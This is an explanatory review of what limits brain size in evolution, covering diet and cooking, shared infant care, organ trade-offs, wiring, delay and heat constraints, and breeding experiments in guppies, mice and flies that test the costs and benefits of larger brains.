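Cooking softens food and can increase the energy the body absorbs from it. The main problem with cooking as an explanation for the brain's early growth is that the strong evidence of fire dates from long after that growth began. Cornélio and colleagues reviewed archaeological sites with traces of fire and checked whether the traces were clearly associated with tools or human bones. The oldest site they classed as strong evidence, Gesher Benot Ya'aqov in Israel, is about 790,000 years old, and evidence becomes common only in the last 400,000 years. But a *Homo erectus* skull from Koobi Fora in Kenya, dated to 1.75 million years ago, held a brain of 848 cubic centimetres, nearly twice the size of an australopith's.

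Small early fires may have left no trace, so hominins could have cooked long before 790,000 years ago. Burnt bones from two South African caves are 1 to 1.2 million years old, although it isn't clear that anyone cooked there. Cooking more plausibly supplied the energy for the later growth, from about 1,000 to 1,350 cubic centimetres, which overlaps with good evidence of fire. The feeding-hours model also gives the longest feeding times, over nine hours a day, for these later species.

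Experiments have given conflicting results on whether cooking increases the energy animals get from meat. Carmody, Weintraub and Wrangham (2011), in *Energetic consequences of thermal and nonthermal food processing*, reported that mice got more energy from both tubers and meat when the food was cooked. Cornélio and colleagues repeated the test with beef. Over four days, mice on raw and cooked beef had similar changes in weight, though those on cooked beef ate slightly more. Cornélio and colleagues suggest that roasting had melted away some of the fat. The result casts doubt on whether cooking always adds calories to meat, but the experiment was short and did not include tubers, which are starchy and may benefit more from cooking. It also couldn't show how much chewing time cooking saves, which matters most if feeding hours limit brain size.

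Cornélio and colleagues think that meat, seeds and stone tools explain the early increase in energy better than cooking does. The timing fits, because hominins were butchering animals before their brains grew much. Early stone tools could also have provided some of the benefits of cooking, since slicing meat and pounding tubers reduces the chewing they need. No one has measured how many extra calories per hour this gave hominins, but they probably needed only a modest improvement over apes.

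### Food for the young

Even if adults could find enough food, a young animal might not be able to, because it has to build its brain before the brain can help it find food. Van Schaik and colleagues call this a bootstrapping problem. Young animals are also small and inexperienced, and adults may keep them away from the best feeding places. Their brains take a larger share of their energy than adult brains do. This energy use can't be put off when food runs short, because even a temporary shortage can do lasting damage to a growing brain. A larger brain makes the problem worse, since it uses more energy and takes longer to become useful.

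Parents can solve this by supplying the energy through eggs, the womb, milk or food. Van Schaik and colleagues note that brain growth in many vertebrates slows sharply at about the age when parents stop providing, and that in mammals it is largely complete by weaning. This fits their argument, but parents may also stop providing once their young have brains developed enough to let them feed themselves. They also note that birds and mammals, which invest heavily in their young, have brains about ten times as large for their body size as fish, amphibians and reptiles. That comparison is less informative because birds and mammals also have far higher metabolic rates.

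Burkart and colleagues argue that a better diet alone could not have supported larger human brains, because the best foods are hard to get with a helpless baby. A woman might be able to hunt or gather enough for herself, but while carrying a child she would struggle to feed them both. Cooking doesn't remove the problem, since someone still has to bring the food. So others in the group must either look after the baby or share their food.

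They also cite an estimate of the "gray ceiling", the brain size at which births would no longer replace deaths. It is about 665 cubic centimetres for primates that raise their young without help, and extra food for the mother would not be enough to remove it. The average brain size of female great apes ranges from 326 cubic centimetres in bonobos to 434 in gorillas, while women average 1,213. Human mothers get past the ceiling because help from others lets them wean early and have their next child long before the last one can support itself.

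The figure of 665 is uncertain, since no living primate that breeds without help has a brain that large. If it is roughly correct, *Homo erectus* must have had help with its young by 1.75 million years ago, when its brain had reached about 850 cubic centimetres. Burkart and colleagues go further, arguing that shared care came before the growth in brain size and made it possible. They cite teeth that suggest australopiths already weaned their young earlier than other apes do. But the order is hard to establish from fossils, and because van Schaik co-wrote both of these papers and the expensive brain framework, they don't independently support one another.

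### Trade-offs in living animals

If energy is tight, living animals with larger brains should have less of something else, such as gut tissue. Mammals show no such trade-off between brain and gut, but researchers have found one in several amphibians and in cichlid fish from Lake Tanganyika, and breeding experiments with guppies support it. BioTechniques' *The burden of being brainy* reports that a comparison of 30 species of elephant fish, some of which have brains as large for their bodies as ours, found no strong relation between brain size and the size of other organs.

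Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Elevational Variation in Organ Size and Brain–Viscera Energetic Trade-Offs*, looked for trade-offs within one species. They dissected 167 Minshan toads from three sites on the Tibetan Plateau, between 2,594 and 3,441 metres above sea level. After they adjusted for body condition, toads with larger brains also tended to have larger guts, livers, kidneys, lungs and testes. The only negative relation was at the middle site, where females with larger brains tended to have smaller ovaries. Deng and colleagues suggest that moderate food shortage there forced a trade-off between brain and eggs. But they didn't measure the food supply, and this was one of 21 comparisons between the brain and another organ at a given site. With that many comparisons, about one should pass the usual test of statistical significance by chance.

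The positive relations don't rule out a trade-off either. A toad that finds more food can grow both a larger brain and a larger liver. Growing a larger brain may still leave it with a smaller liver than it would otherwise have, but we would only see this by comparing toads that had eaten the same amount. Comparisons between species have a similar weakness. *Reconsidering the evolution of brain, cognition, and behavior in birds and mammals* describes a reported link between brain size and mating system that changed once the analysis also accounted for how the animals forage. Experiments that control food or breed animals for brain size are therefore more informative than measurements of wild animals.

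Longman, Stock and Wells (2017), in *A trade-off between cognitive and physical performance*, tested for competition between brain and muscle in humans. Sixty-two male student rowers rowed as hard as they could for three minutes, and on another day spent three minutes memorising a list of 75 words. When they did both at once on a third day, the average number of words they remembered fell from 29.1 to 26.3, and their average power fell from 390 to 340 watts. Power fell by a slightly larger percentage than recall (12.6% against 9.7%). Longman and colleagues take this as a sign that the body puts the brain's supply of glucose and oxygen ahead of the muscles', though they say the mechanism is unclear.

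This explanation is unlikely because memorising words takes far too little extra energy to account for the lost power. Losing 50 watts for three minutes means about 2.1 kcal less work. On the oxygen estimate, the entire brain uses only about 0.8 kcal in that time, and a mental task often adds less than 5% to that. The rowers probably did worse because it is hard to concentrate on two things at once. We can therefore learn little from the experiment about whether a larger brain forces the body to do without something else over a lifetime.

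### Affordable and worthwhile

A richer diet, a smaller gut or help with the children could each have given hominins enough energy for a larger brain, but none of them explains why the energy went to the brain. An animal with 300 spare kcal a day could instead grow a bigger body, store fat or have more offspring. Selection favours a larger brain only if using the energy for the brain increases fitness more than other uses would.

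Ben-Dor and Barkai (2026), in *Through Time and Across Traits*, make this distinction when they sort explanations of human evolution. They class the expensive tissue hypothesis and the expensive brain framework as accounts of mechanism, because these describe how hominins met the energy costs of a large brain rather than what it was for. They also argue that a one-off change cannot explain growth that continued, with interruptions, for about two million years. In the earlier example, making energy easier to obtain raises the optimal brain size, but brains should stop growing once they reach it. For growth to continue, costs had to keep falling or benefits had to keep rising. Ben-Dor and Barkai favour rising benefits and suggest that hunters needed more skill as large prey became scarce. This hypothesis is their own, but the argument that a one-off change cannot explain continued growth doesn't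 depend on it.

It is often hard to tell whether an animal can't find enough food to support a larger brain or wouldn't benefit overall from having one. Orangutans on Borneo, where food is poorer, have smaller skull capacities than those on Sumatra. Perhaps Bornean orangutans would do better with larger brains but can't find the food to support them. Or perhaps they could find the food but would lose more fitness from the extra feeding time than they gained from thinking better. Richer food would allow larger brains to evolve in either case, so we can't tell from the difference between the islands which explanation is right.

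In hominins, the ability to get enough energy for a larger brain was probably connected to the benefits of having one. Fonseca-Azevedo and Herculano-Houzel suggest that cooking supplied energy and freed time for activities in which a larger brain was useful. Cornélio and colleagues emphasise tools and cooperative hunting, which take skill and bring in more food. If larger brains made hominins better at getting food, the food supply was partly a result of brain size, and a limit calculated from a gorilla's diet would not have applied to them.

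## Do wiring, signal delay and heat limit larger brains?

Even with enough food, a larger brain may not work well. Signals between its neurons have farther to travel, and the fibres that carry them take up space, use energy and give off heat. Some researchers think these physical problems set the ultimate limit on intelligence, and that humans are already close to it.

### Longer distances

A sphere with the volume of a human brain, 1,350 cubic centimetres, is 13.7 centimetres across. At 10 metres per second, an illustrative speed for a fibre with myelin, a signal crosses it in 13.7 milliseconds. Width grows with the cube root of volume, so doubling the volume makes the sphere 26% wider, or 17.3 centimetres across, and the signal then takes 17.3 milliseconds.

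The extra 3.6 milliseconds hardly matters for a single signal, but a task that needs 50 such crossings, one after another, takes 180 milliseconds longer. Delays can also make it harder for a neuron to combine signals from different places, because the signals have to arrive at nearly the same time.

Thicker axons carry signals faster, but the gain depends on whether they have myelin. In grey matter, which contains the cell bodies and most of the synapses, most axons lack myelin, and speed rises only with the square root of thickness. Karbowski (2014), in *Constancy and trade-offs in the neuroanatomical and metabolic design*, points out that doubling the speed there would require axons four times as thick and make grey matter use four times as much energy. White matter consists mainly of long axons between distant regions. Most of these have myelin, and their speed rises roughly in proportion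 to their thickness. White-matter axons would need to be 26% thicker to bring the crossing time back to 13.7 milliseconds.

### Room for the wiring

Thicker fibres push neurons apart, so signals have to travel farther. If a brain doubled its neurons and long fibres, the fibres would have to thicken to prevent extra delay. If the brain's volume only doubled, each fibre would be 26% longer and would need to be 26% thicker, which would double the fibre's volume. With twice as many fibres, there would be four times as much white matter. White matter makes up about 35% of a human brain, so with the rest doubled, the whole brain would be 2.7 times as large, and the fibres would have to become longer and thicker again.

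To see where this ends, let n be the factor by which the number of neurons increases and v the factor by which brain volume increases. Everything except white matter grows by n. White matter grows by n × v, because there are n times as many fibres and each has v times the volume:

v = 0.65n + 0.35nv

Doubling the number of neurons makes the brain 4.3 times as large, and increasing it 2.5-fold makes the brain 13 times as large. Beyond about a 2.9-fold increase, the equation has no solution, because the fibres always need more room than the enlarged brain provides.

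Real brains don't keep delays constant. Karbowski (2003), in *How does connectivity between cortical areas depend on brain size?*, derived a formula for the trade-off between wiring, connectivity and delay. It treats the cortex as a set of distinct areas, such as those for vision and touch:

white matter ÷ grey matter ∝ G^−0.1 × K^3 × Q^1.5 ÷ T^2

Here G is the volume of grey matter, K is the number of areas, Q is the chance that two areas have a direct connection, and T is the average delay between areas. The number of areas grows roughly as G^0.4. If Q and T stayed constant, white matter would grow as G^2.1, but the measured exponent is only 1.22 to 1.33. By Karbowski's estimates, delay rises as G^0.20 and connectivity falls as G^−0.28, which is about enough to explain the difference. If grey matter doubles, the results are:

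| | With constant connectivity and delay | In real brains |
|---|---|---|
| White matter | 4.3 times as large | 2.3 to 2.5 times as large |
| Delay between areas | unchanged | 15% longer |
| Chance of a direct connection | unchanged | 18% lower |

The last two figures for real brains are rough because they depend on axon lengths in four species, and Karbowski calculated three of those lengths from other data. He also considers the case where axons lengthen in proportion to the width of the white matter. Connectivity would then hardly fall, but delays would rise by 27 to 30%.

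White matter takes up a larger share of the brain as brain size increases. Hofman (2014), in *Evolution of the human brain*, reports that it rises from 9% in pygmy marmosets to about 35% in humans. He predicts that a primate brain of 3,000 cubic centimetres would contain about 1,470 cubic centimetres of white matter. About 60% of the volume added beyond that of a human brain would be wiring.

More recent figures suggest that white matter's share of brain volume rises less steadily with brain size. *Scaling Principles of White Matter Connectivity*, a 2021 study, gives 27% for macaques and 40 to 41% for both chimpanzees and humans. Hofman's trend would put chimpanzees at only about 30%. If the newer figures are right, white matter takes up hardly any more of the human brain than of the chimpanzee brain, even though the human brain is more than three times as large.

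Researchers disagree about how much delays increase with brain size. The 2012 review *Communication and wiring in the cortical connectome* holds that thicker axons and more myelin help preserve the timing of signals. *Scaling in Colloidal and Biological Networks* (2020) adds that brain rhythms often have similar frequencies in small and large brains. But *The hypothesis of neuronal interconnectivity as a function of brain size* (2014) argues that long-distance delays must increase, because fibres don't seem to thicken enough to prevent it.

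Both sides could be right about different fibres. *Distribution of axon diameters in cortical white matter*, a 2014 electron microscopy study, cites evidence that most axons are about as thin in large brains as in small ones, while a few are much thicker. Those few could carry the fastest signals without added delay even if the average delay increased. The study also suggests that slow fibres may be useful for more than saving space. *How axon and dendrite branching are guided* (2022) concluded that neurons in larger animals do have longer delays.

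### Fewer connections and more regions

If every neuron in the human cortex were connected directly to every other, the cortex would be impossibly large. Karbowski puts the number of neurons at about 20 billion, so connecting them all would take 400 billion billion synapses. The density of synapses is similar across mammals, at about 500 billion per cubic centimetre. The cortex would therefore need a volume of 800 cubic metres, about a third of an Olympic swimming pool.

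Each neuron connects to only a tiny fraction of the others, and the fraction shrinks as brains grow. The chance that two neurons in the cortex are connected is about 7 in 10,000 in a mouse but only 1 or 2 in a million in a human. In his 2014 review, Karbowski calculates that this chance scales with cortical volume to the power −0.76 in primates and −0.26 in rodents. If a primate's cortex doubles in size, it gains 84% more neurons and each neuron has about 9% more synapses, so the chance of a connection falls by 41%. In rodents it falls by only 16%, mainly because the cortex gains fewer neurons. The lower chance of connection in primates is therefore partly a result of having more neurons to connect, and doesn't mean that their brains have a worse design.

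Larger brains have more areas, with dense connections inside each area and fewer between them. Karbowski estimates that an average area connects directly to 30% of the others in a mouse and 8% in a human. These percentages depend heavily on how anatomists divide up the cortex. For the mouse, one division gives 13% and another gives 71 to 89%. The typical route between areas changes much less with brain size. In rats, cats and macaques, a signal between two areas usually passes through at most one other area.

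The neurobiologist Mark Changizi thinks that having more specialised areas, often seen as a sign of intelligence, mainly compensates for the difficulty of connecting a large brain (reported in Fox, 2011). If so, some of the complexity of large brains only makes up for their size. But the remaining long connections may matter a great deal for thinking. *The Physical Limits to Genius*, an updated version of Fox's Scientific American article, describes a 2014 study in which people with shorter paths between brain areas tended to have higher IQs. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that reducing wiring too much could make a brain less able.

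### Thin fibres and random signals

Thinner axons would leave room for more neurons without enlarging the brain. However, the ion channels that produce electrical signals sometimes open at random, because heat makes molecules move. One accidental opening has little effect in a thick axon, because it has so many channels, but in a very thin axon it can set off a spike that no other neuron triggered.

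Simon Laughlin, who co-wrote the energy budget for grey matter, told Fox that axons become far too noisy at about 150 to 200 nanometres across. The brain's thinnest axons probably already produce about six accidental spikes a second, and slightly thinner ones would produce more than 100. *Thermodynamic constraints on neural dimensions, firing rates, brain temperature and size* (Karbowski, 2009) cites a noise limit of 100 nanometres and a structural limit of 60 nanometres. The average axon in the cortex is about 300 nanometres across, so many axons could in principle be thinner, but the thinnest are close to the noise limit.

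Noise constrains brain size only indirectly, by limiting how small the parts of a brain can be. This makes it harder to add neurons without adding volume, and more volume means signals travel farther and take longer to arrive.

### Getting rid of heat

Doubling a brain's volume increases its surface area by only 59%, while Karbowski estimated in an earlier paper that it raises energy use by about 82%. The brain loses heat through its surface and through blood, which carries heat away from deep inside. Larger brains would run hotter if they lost heat only through their surface, but they also have more blood flowing through them.

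Karbowski's 2009 model includes both kinds of cooling. In the middle of a large brain, where the surface is too far away to help, the tissue is warmer than the incoming blood by about:

heat produced per unit volume ÷ (blood flow per unit volume × heat capacity of blood)

Brain size enters this formula only through the rates of heat production and blood flow, which both fall slightly as brains get larger (with exponents of about −0.15 and −0.10). Because heat production falls a little faster, the middle of a larger brain should be very slightly cooler if these trends continue. Karbowski calculates that the deep brain is 0.1 to 0.2°C warmer than the blood in most of the mammals he examined. Damage would begin at a difference of about 5°C.

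His model may understate the heat. It includes 5.5 watts from human grey matter, but the oxygen estimate given earlier implies about 18 watts for the whole brain. Even more than tripling the heat, though, would raise the temperature difference to only about 0.6°C. Thinner axons produce more heat for their volume, but they would overheat the brain only if they were less than 26 nanometres across, and noise would make them useless well before they were that thin. Hot weather or poor blood flow would reduce the safety margin, but heat seems unlikely to limit brain size.

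### Are human brains near a maximum?

Hofman argues that with the human brain "we have nearly reached the limits of biological intelligence". But he also estimates that processing capacity would peak at a brain size of about 3,500 cubic centimetres, two to three times the size of ours. Reaching that size would take another 2,150 cubic centimetres, more than twice what hominins have gained in the last three million years. His estimate supports the view that processing capacity has a maximum, but not that our brains are close to the size at which it occurs. We could still be close to the maximum in ability if most of the extra volume added very little.

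The figure of 3,500 is also uncertain, because no primate has a brain close to that size. In Hofman's data, cortical grey matter takes up about half the brain in humans, and its share hardly changes with brain size. If white matter also took up about half of a 3,000-cubic-centimetre brain, almost nothing would be left for the cerebellum, which normally makes up 10 to 15% of the brain. At least one of these trends would have to change before brains got that large, so we can't reliably estimate a maximum size from them.

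In Fox's article, Vijay Balasubramanian, a physicist who studies how neurons code information, more modestly predicts that adding neurons brings diminishing returns. Laughlin agrees, and doubts that brain function has a hard limit like the speed of light. Karbowski's scaling relations fit this view better than Hofman's, because each doubling of grey matter brings more neurons but also longer delays, sparser connections and more white matter, and growth doesn't suddenly become impossible at any size. The earlier calculation's limit of 2.9 times as many neurons applies only if delays can never increase, so it doesn't apply to an animal that can tolerate slightly slower signals.

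Thinking ability could still peak at some brain size if longer delays eventually did more harm than extra neurons did good. The scaling relations alone can't show where that would happen, because they measure the drawbacks of wiring but not what the extra neurons contribute to thinking.

Fox also reports the biologist Gerhard Roth's observation that honeybees, octopuses, crows and mammals have the same basic circuits for tasks such as vision and navigation, although their brains look very different. This could mean that evolution has already found a circuit design that is hard to improve. Even if so, a larger brain could contain more copies of the same circuits, so this is little evidence about the best brain size.

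Research since 2020 has changed the estimated costs more than the overall picture. The newer white-matter figures make human wiring look less unusual for an ape, and the 2022 work on branching supports the view that delays grow with brain size. The extra myelin on human fast-spiking neurons, which Szegedi and colleagues reviewed in 2026, probably offsets some of the delay as well as saving energy. None of this work establishes a maximum brain size.

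### Elephants, whales and birds

Mahon gives maximum brain weights of 6 kilograms for elephants and 9.2 kilograms for sperm whales, so wiring, signal delay and heat don't prevent a mammal from living with a brain more than six times as heavy as ours. But nobody has shown that elephants or whales are more intelligent than humans, so the extra tissue may do little to improve thinking.

Brains of the same weight can contain very different numbers of neurons. According to Scientific American, elephant neurons are six times as large as human ones, and 97% of an elephant's neurons are in the cerebellum, which helps control movement. An elephant would need more than 500 billion neurons in total, about six times as many as a human, for the other 3% to match the roughly 16 billion in the human cortex. Roth makes a similar point about elephants and whales, whose neurons are widely spaced, so signals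 have farther to travel.

Primates gain more neurons than rodents do from the same increase in brain weight, so a rodent with as many neurons as a human would need a 45-kilogram brain, according to Scientific American. *Different scaling of white matter volume, cortical connectivity, and gyrification*, a 2013 comparison of rodents and primates, reports that a rodent cortex with twice as many neurons has about four times as much white matter and axons that are 25% thicker. The benefit of an extra gram of brain therefore depends on the kind of tissue the animal has, and a limit calculated for rodents would greatly underestimate the limit for primates.

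Birds show that primate brains aren't the most compact design either. Crows and their relatives are capable of sophisticated behaviour with brains of only 6 to 15 grams. *Biology, geometry and information*, a 2021 essay, notes that bird brains are lighter than mammal brains and organised differently, yet can support comparable intelligence. Birds tend to pack more neurons into each gram than primates do. We don't know whether such dense packing would work in a brain of human size, since a small brain benefits partly from its short connections. Evolution has to modify existing brains, so primates may be unable to evolve bird-like tissue even if it would work better. That could limit the human brain without limiting biological intelligence in general.

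## What does a larger brain give back?

Researchers can measure how many calories brain tissue uses, how many years it takes to grow and how many milliseconds of delay it adds, but its benefits are harder to measure. Species with larger brains also differ in diet, lifespan and social life, and any of these could explain why they survive longer or solve more problems. Breeding experiments avoid much of this difficulty, because they change brain size or learning ability within a single species.

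### Guppies bred for brain size

Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues (2013), in *Artificial Selection on Relative Brain Size in the Guppy*, bred guppies, small tropical fish that reproduce quickly, for larger and smaller brains. They had to dissect a fish to weigh its brain, so they let each pair breed first, then measured the parents and decided which offspring to keep. They began with three populations of 75 pairs. From each, they started a large-brained line with the young of the 15 pairs that had the largest brains for their body length, and a small-brained line with the young of the 15 pairs that had the smallest. They repeated the selection every generation.

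After two generations, the lines differed in brain size by 9%. By the fifth generation, the difference was 15.4% and the large-brained fish had 11.9% more neurons, according to *Brain size does not predict learning strategies* (Boussard, Buechel and colleagues, 2020). Adult body size and the proportions of the brain regions did not change, so comparing the lines comes close to testing the effect of brain size alone.

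In the first learning test, each fish saw a card with four symbols at one end of its tank and a card with two at the other, with food at only one end. The researchers then took the food away and noted which card the fish swam to first. Large-brained females chose correctly more often. But in the same experiment, the large-brained fish had smaller guts and fewer offspring.

Two other biologists, Susan Healy and Candy Rowe, doubted that the test had measured learning. They suggested that small-brained fish might have eaten less during training and so had less chance to learn, or that large-brained fish might have preferred one of the cards. In *The benefit of evolving a larger brain*, Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues (2013) replied that the fish got no other food, so all of them must have fed during training, and that untrained fish from the same lines had shown no significant preference for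 either card. The first answer is convincing, but the second is weaker because a non-significant result can't rule out a preference. However, large-brained fish also did better in later tests that used different tasks. For example, Kotrschal, Corral-Lopez and colleagues (2014) found that large-brained males were quicker to learn the route through a maze to a female.

Boussard and colleagues gave 96 females a harder problem. Each fish learned which of two discs, red or yellow, hid food. The researchers swapped the colours after every 30 trials, ten times in all. A fish that learned the general rule, to switch colours when the current one stops working, should have needed fewer trials to adjust after each successive swap. Instead, both the small-brained and large-brained lines got worse. On the last day of the final round, small-brained females chose correctly 63% of the time and large-brained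 females 68%, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

Large-brained fish learned faster within each round. They also made more mistakes on the first trial after a swap. Boussard and colleagues interpret this as a sign of better memory, because a fish that clearly remembers last week's colour will pick the wrong one. Stubbornness would produce the same mistakes, but it fits poorly with how quickly these fish then relearned. So about 12% more neurons seem to have improved learning and memory without producing a new way of solving the problem.

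### Survival with and without predators

In *Brain size affects female but not male survival under predation threat*, Kotrschal, Buechel and colleagues (2015) tested whether larger brains help guppies stay alive. They built six artificial streams and put 800 adults in each, with equal numbers of each sex and brain type. After a settling-in period, they added a pike cichlid, a fish that preys on guppies in the wild, and counted the survivors 13 weeks later. In *Large brains, short life*, Kotrschal, Corral-Lopez and Kolm (2019) kept guppies alone in tanks with plenty of food and no predators until they died.

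| | Large-brained | Small-brained |
|---|---|---|
| Females alive after 13 weeks with a predator | 50.2% | 43.6% |
| Males alive after 13 weeks with a predator | 38.3% | 40.0% |
| Average lifespan without predators | 1,044 days | 1,274 days |

When a predator was present, 15% more large-brained females survived than small-brained females. The difference between the males was small and could easily be chance. Large-brained males are more colourful, which may make them easier to see and cancel out any advantage in avoiding the predator. Large-brained fish also explore more and have a weaker hormonal response to stress, so some of the females' advantage could come from temperament rather than better thinking.

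Without predators, large-brained fish of both sexes died about 18% sooner. The same group had earlier found that large-brained fish have a weaker innate immune response, so their bodies may put less energy into upkeep. A shorter natural lifespan would matter little in the streams, where more than half the guppies died within 13 weeks and, at that rate, hardly any would reach old age. Escaping a predator would help them a lot. In a pool without predators, the larger brain could easily lower fitness.

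The stream experiment doesn't show which line would have left more descendants, because Kotrschal and colleagues counted survivors, not young. If 15% more large-brained females survive, they produce more young in total as long as each survivor has no more than 13% fewer. The researchers also fed the fish nearly as much as they would eat, which hides much of the disadvantage of a large brain's higher energy use. The experiment is good evidence that extra brain tissue can have a positive marginal return, but the net marginal return could still be negative.

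### Better learning without a larger brain

Leslie Aiello, who co-developed the expensive tissue hypothesis, was wary of extending the first guppy results to other animals. She told National Geographic, in *Scientists breed smarter fish but reveal the costs of big brains*, that she would like to see similar work in mammals such as mice. *Evolution of cellular architecture and function of the hippocampus* (Goncerzewicz, Bonda-Ostaszewska and colleagues, 2025) reports a closely related experiment, using mice from lines bred for high or low resting metabolic rate rather than for brain size. The two lines differed in that rate by 50%.

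The high-metabolism mice had done better in two learning tasks, one involving a reward and the other an unpleasant stimulus. Yet their brains were no larger than those of the low-metabolism mice, and neither was their hippocampus, a region essential for forming memories. Their neurons did have more dendritic spines, the tiny outgrowths that receive signals from other neurons, in the part of the hippocampus where most signals arrive. Their hippocampus also contained more of an enzyme that cells use to release energy. Better learning in these mice may have required more energy per gram of brain rather than a larger brain.

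This evidence is less secure than the guppy evidence. Kotrschal's group had three lines of each kind, but the mouse study had only one high-metabolism line and one low-metabolism line, so some differences may be genetic accidents in two small populations. Most of the results had borderline statistical significance, and the spine counts came from five mice per line, though Goncerzewicz and colleagues calculated that the difference in spines was so large that it was unlikely to be an accident. Neuron density was higher in the high-metabolism mice than in ordinary mice, but not reliably higher than in the low-metabolism mice, so extra neurons probably don't explain the difference in learning.

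Fruit flies show more clearly that better learning can evolve and that it has costs. In *Experimental evolution of learning ability in fruit flies*, Mery and Kawecki (2002) kept populations for 51 generations in conditions that favoured flies that could learn where to lay their eggs. Within about 20 generations, these flies learned markedly better than flies from control populations. *A fitness cost of learning ability in Drosophila melanogaster* (Mery and Kawecki, 2003) reported that their larvae had also become worse competitors. The larvae had this disadvantage long before they could lay eggs and use the skill, so it looks like a cost of having the ability, whether or not a fly ever uses it.

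Flies bred to learn better also died younger. *Learning ability and longevity* (2008) describes this as the strongest side effect of breeding for learning. It also found that flies bred for long life were almost 40% worse at learning when young, though the difference disappeared with age. Because the trade-off appears in both directions, it is unlikely to be an accident of one breeding programme. *Reduced learning ability as a consequence of evolutionary adaptation to nutritional stress* (2008) found that flies that had adapted to poor food also learned less well.

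These drawbacks may explain why ordinary flies don't learn as well as they could. The starting populations already had the genetic variation needed for better learning, and flies go through 20 generations quickly. If the benefits of better learning had outweighed the drawbacks in their usual environment, selection should have favoured it already. However, the drawbacks aren't equally large in all insects. Liefting, Rohmann and colleagues (2019), in *What are the costs of learning?*, found only modest trade-offs for fast learning in a parasitoid wasp, whose young feed on other insects.

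It also matters where in the brain the extra tissue goes. Another set of guppy lines differs by about 10% in the size of the telencephalon, the front part of a fish's brain. *Collective decision-making under predator threat is faster in guppy shoals* reports that shoals from the larger-telencephalon lines made decisions faster under threat from a predator. The results for individual fish are mixed. *Brain morphology correlates of learning and cognitive flexibility in a fish species* describes an earlier experiment in which males from the larger-telencephalon lines showed more self-control. Its own tests of females from the same generation found no difference between the two sets of lines in telencephalon size or performance. Among individual females, however, a larger telencephalon went with better performance.

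Comparisons between distant species also suggest that how a brain is organised matters a lot. In one test of self-control, an animal sees food inside a transparent cylinder and has to go round to the open end instead of bumping into the side. Mammals and birds with larger brains tend to do better. But *Inhibitory control in teleost fish* reports that guppies matched most of the mammals and birds, and that only monkeys and apes clearly did better. Either a tiny brain with suitable circuits can solve the task, or the test is too easy to separate most species. Animals can also improve at such detours through simple learning, so the guppies' success may be weak evidence of self-control.

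### Do cleverer animals leave more offspring?

Wild animals have to bear all the costs of their brains, so comparing individuals in the wild should come closer to measuring the net return. *How does cognition determine an individual's fitness?* (Madden, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) covers 45 studies that gave mental tests to animals of 26 species and then tracked their fitness, or a stand-in such as survival to the next year. Of the 211 relationships reported between test performance and fitness, 149 (71%) were not statistically significant. In 48 of the other 62, animals that scored higher on the test fared better, and in 14 they fared worse.

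If cognition made no difference to fitness, 211 independent tests would produce about five significant results in each direction by chance. The 48 benefits reported are far more than that, so some are probably real. But the count may be inflated, because journals publish significant results more readily. Also, 43 of the 62 significant relationships came with a restriction, such as holding only for one sex or for animals of a certain weight, and testing enough subgroups will produce some significant results by chance. Larger studies also reported significant results less often, although a real effect should be easier to detect in a larger sample.

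Counting significant results can easily miss real benefits when studies are small. Madden and colleagues had planned to combine the effect sizes but decided that the data were not good enough. None of the studies measured an animal's lifetime number of offspring. At best, they counted the young that survived from one breeding season, which is a poor guide for animals that breed for many years. That may be why links with survival were more common than links with reproduction. In a statistical model that allowed for other differences between studies, the chance of a significant result was 43% for survival and 9% for reproduction.

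Two of the larger field studies found complicated links between cognition and survival. *Cognitive performance is linked to fitness in a wild primate* (Fichtel, Henke-von der Malsburg and Kappeler, 2023) reports that, among 198 grey mouse lemurs, those with better scores on cognitive tests lived longer. Heavier lemurs and more exploratory ones also lived longer, even though the exploratory lemurs tended to have worse scores. A lemur could apparently do well either by gathering information carefully or by covering more ground. *Cognitive performance is linked to survival in free-living African striped mice* (Rochais, Schradin and Pillay, 2023) reports that, among 143 mice, those that were better at solving problems and at holding back a response survived longer, but a combined score for general intelligence did not predict survival.

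Most such studies last only two or three years. *The evolutionary puzzle of cognition*, a 2025 review, points out that they can miss benefits that depend on rare events. For example, a good memory for distant water holes might matter only in a drought that comes once a decade. In social species, less able animals can also copy or follow the skilled ones, which narrows the fitness gap between them.

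Even perfect data might show only a weak link. In the earlier example of a brain at its optimal size, the net marginal return was zero, so individuals slightly above or below the optimum had almost the same fitness. If better memory requires more brain tissue or energy, a bird with an unusually good memory may find more food but also need more. The weak results are therefore compatible with a large total benefit from cognition, but harder to reconcile with most animals gaining much from a slight improvement in it.

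### Brain size and test scores in people

People with larger brains score slightly higher on intelligence tests, on average. McDaniel (2005), in *Big-brained people are smarter*, combined studies that had measured brain volume in living people and estimated a correlation of about 0.33 between volume and intelligence. Later estimates are lower. Pietschnig and colleagues (2015) estimated 0.24 from data on more than 8,000 people, and found signs that researchers had often left out weak results. Nave and colleagues (2019) found 0.19 in about 13,600 British adults, after adjusting for age, sex, height and other factors. They used a very short test, which probably lowered the figure somewhat.

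A correlation of 0.19 means that brain size accounts for less than 4% of the variation in scores. Brain volume among adults of the same sex typically varies by a little under 10% around the average. A brain that much larger than average predicts a score about three points higher on an IQ scale, where scores typically vary by 15 points around the average.

People with larger brains may score higher for reasons other than the extra tissue. Good nutrition, good health and family wealth in childhood could all improve both brain growth and test performance. Comparing siblings removes many of these differences, because they grow up in the same home. Lee and colleagues (2019) compared siblings using data from about 1,000 people and still found a correlation of 0.18 between brain size and test scores, which makes it more likely that size itself has some effect. But men's brains are about 10% larger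 than women's on average, with little or no difference in average intelligence, so ability can't rise with size at a fixed rate, and how the tissue is organised must matter too.

These correlations describe people whose brains differ by 10 or 20%, so we can't use them to predict the effect of a threefold increase. They also cover only cognitive benefits, and the ability to score a few more points on a test may or may not have helped people in the Pleistocene raise more children.

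### When cognition brings in energy

Some benefits of thinking bring in food, and these can cover the brain's energy costs directly. Heldstab and colleagues give them special importance. They argue that cognition can drive the growth of brains only in lineages where it improves the energy balance, meaning the energy an animal takes in minus the energy it uses. They allow an exception for benefits to survival or reproduction that are large enough to outweigh the energy lost. Leaving aside the cost of slower development, the full condition for a larger brain to evolve would be:

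direct gain in fitness + (extra energy obtained − extra energy used) × fitness per unit of energy > 0

The direct gain covers benefits that don't come through food, such as escaping predators. If cleverer foraging brings in more energy than the extra brain tissue uses, the larger brain needs no other justification. If it brings in less, the direct gain has to make up the difference. The large-brained guppies seem to be an example of the second case. They were no keener to eat than small-brained fish and digested their food no better, so their extra tissue probably brought in little or no energy, but it helped the females survive. A rule that cognition must improve the energy balance would therefore be too strong.

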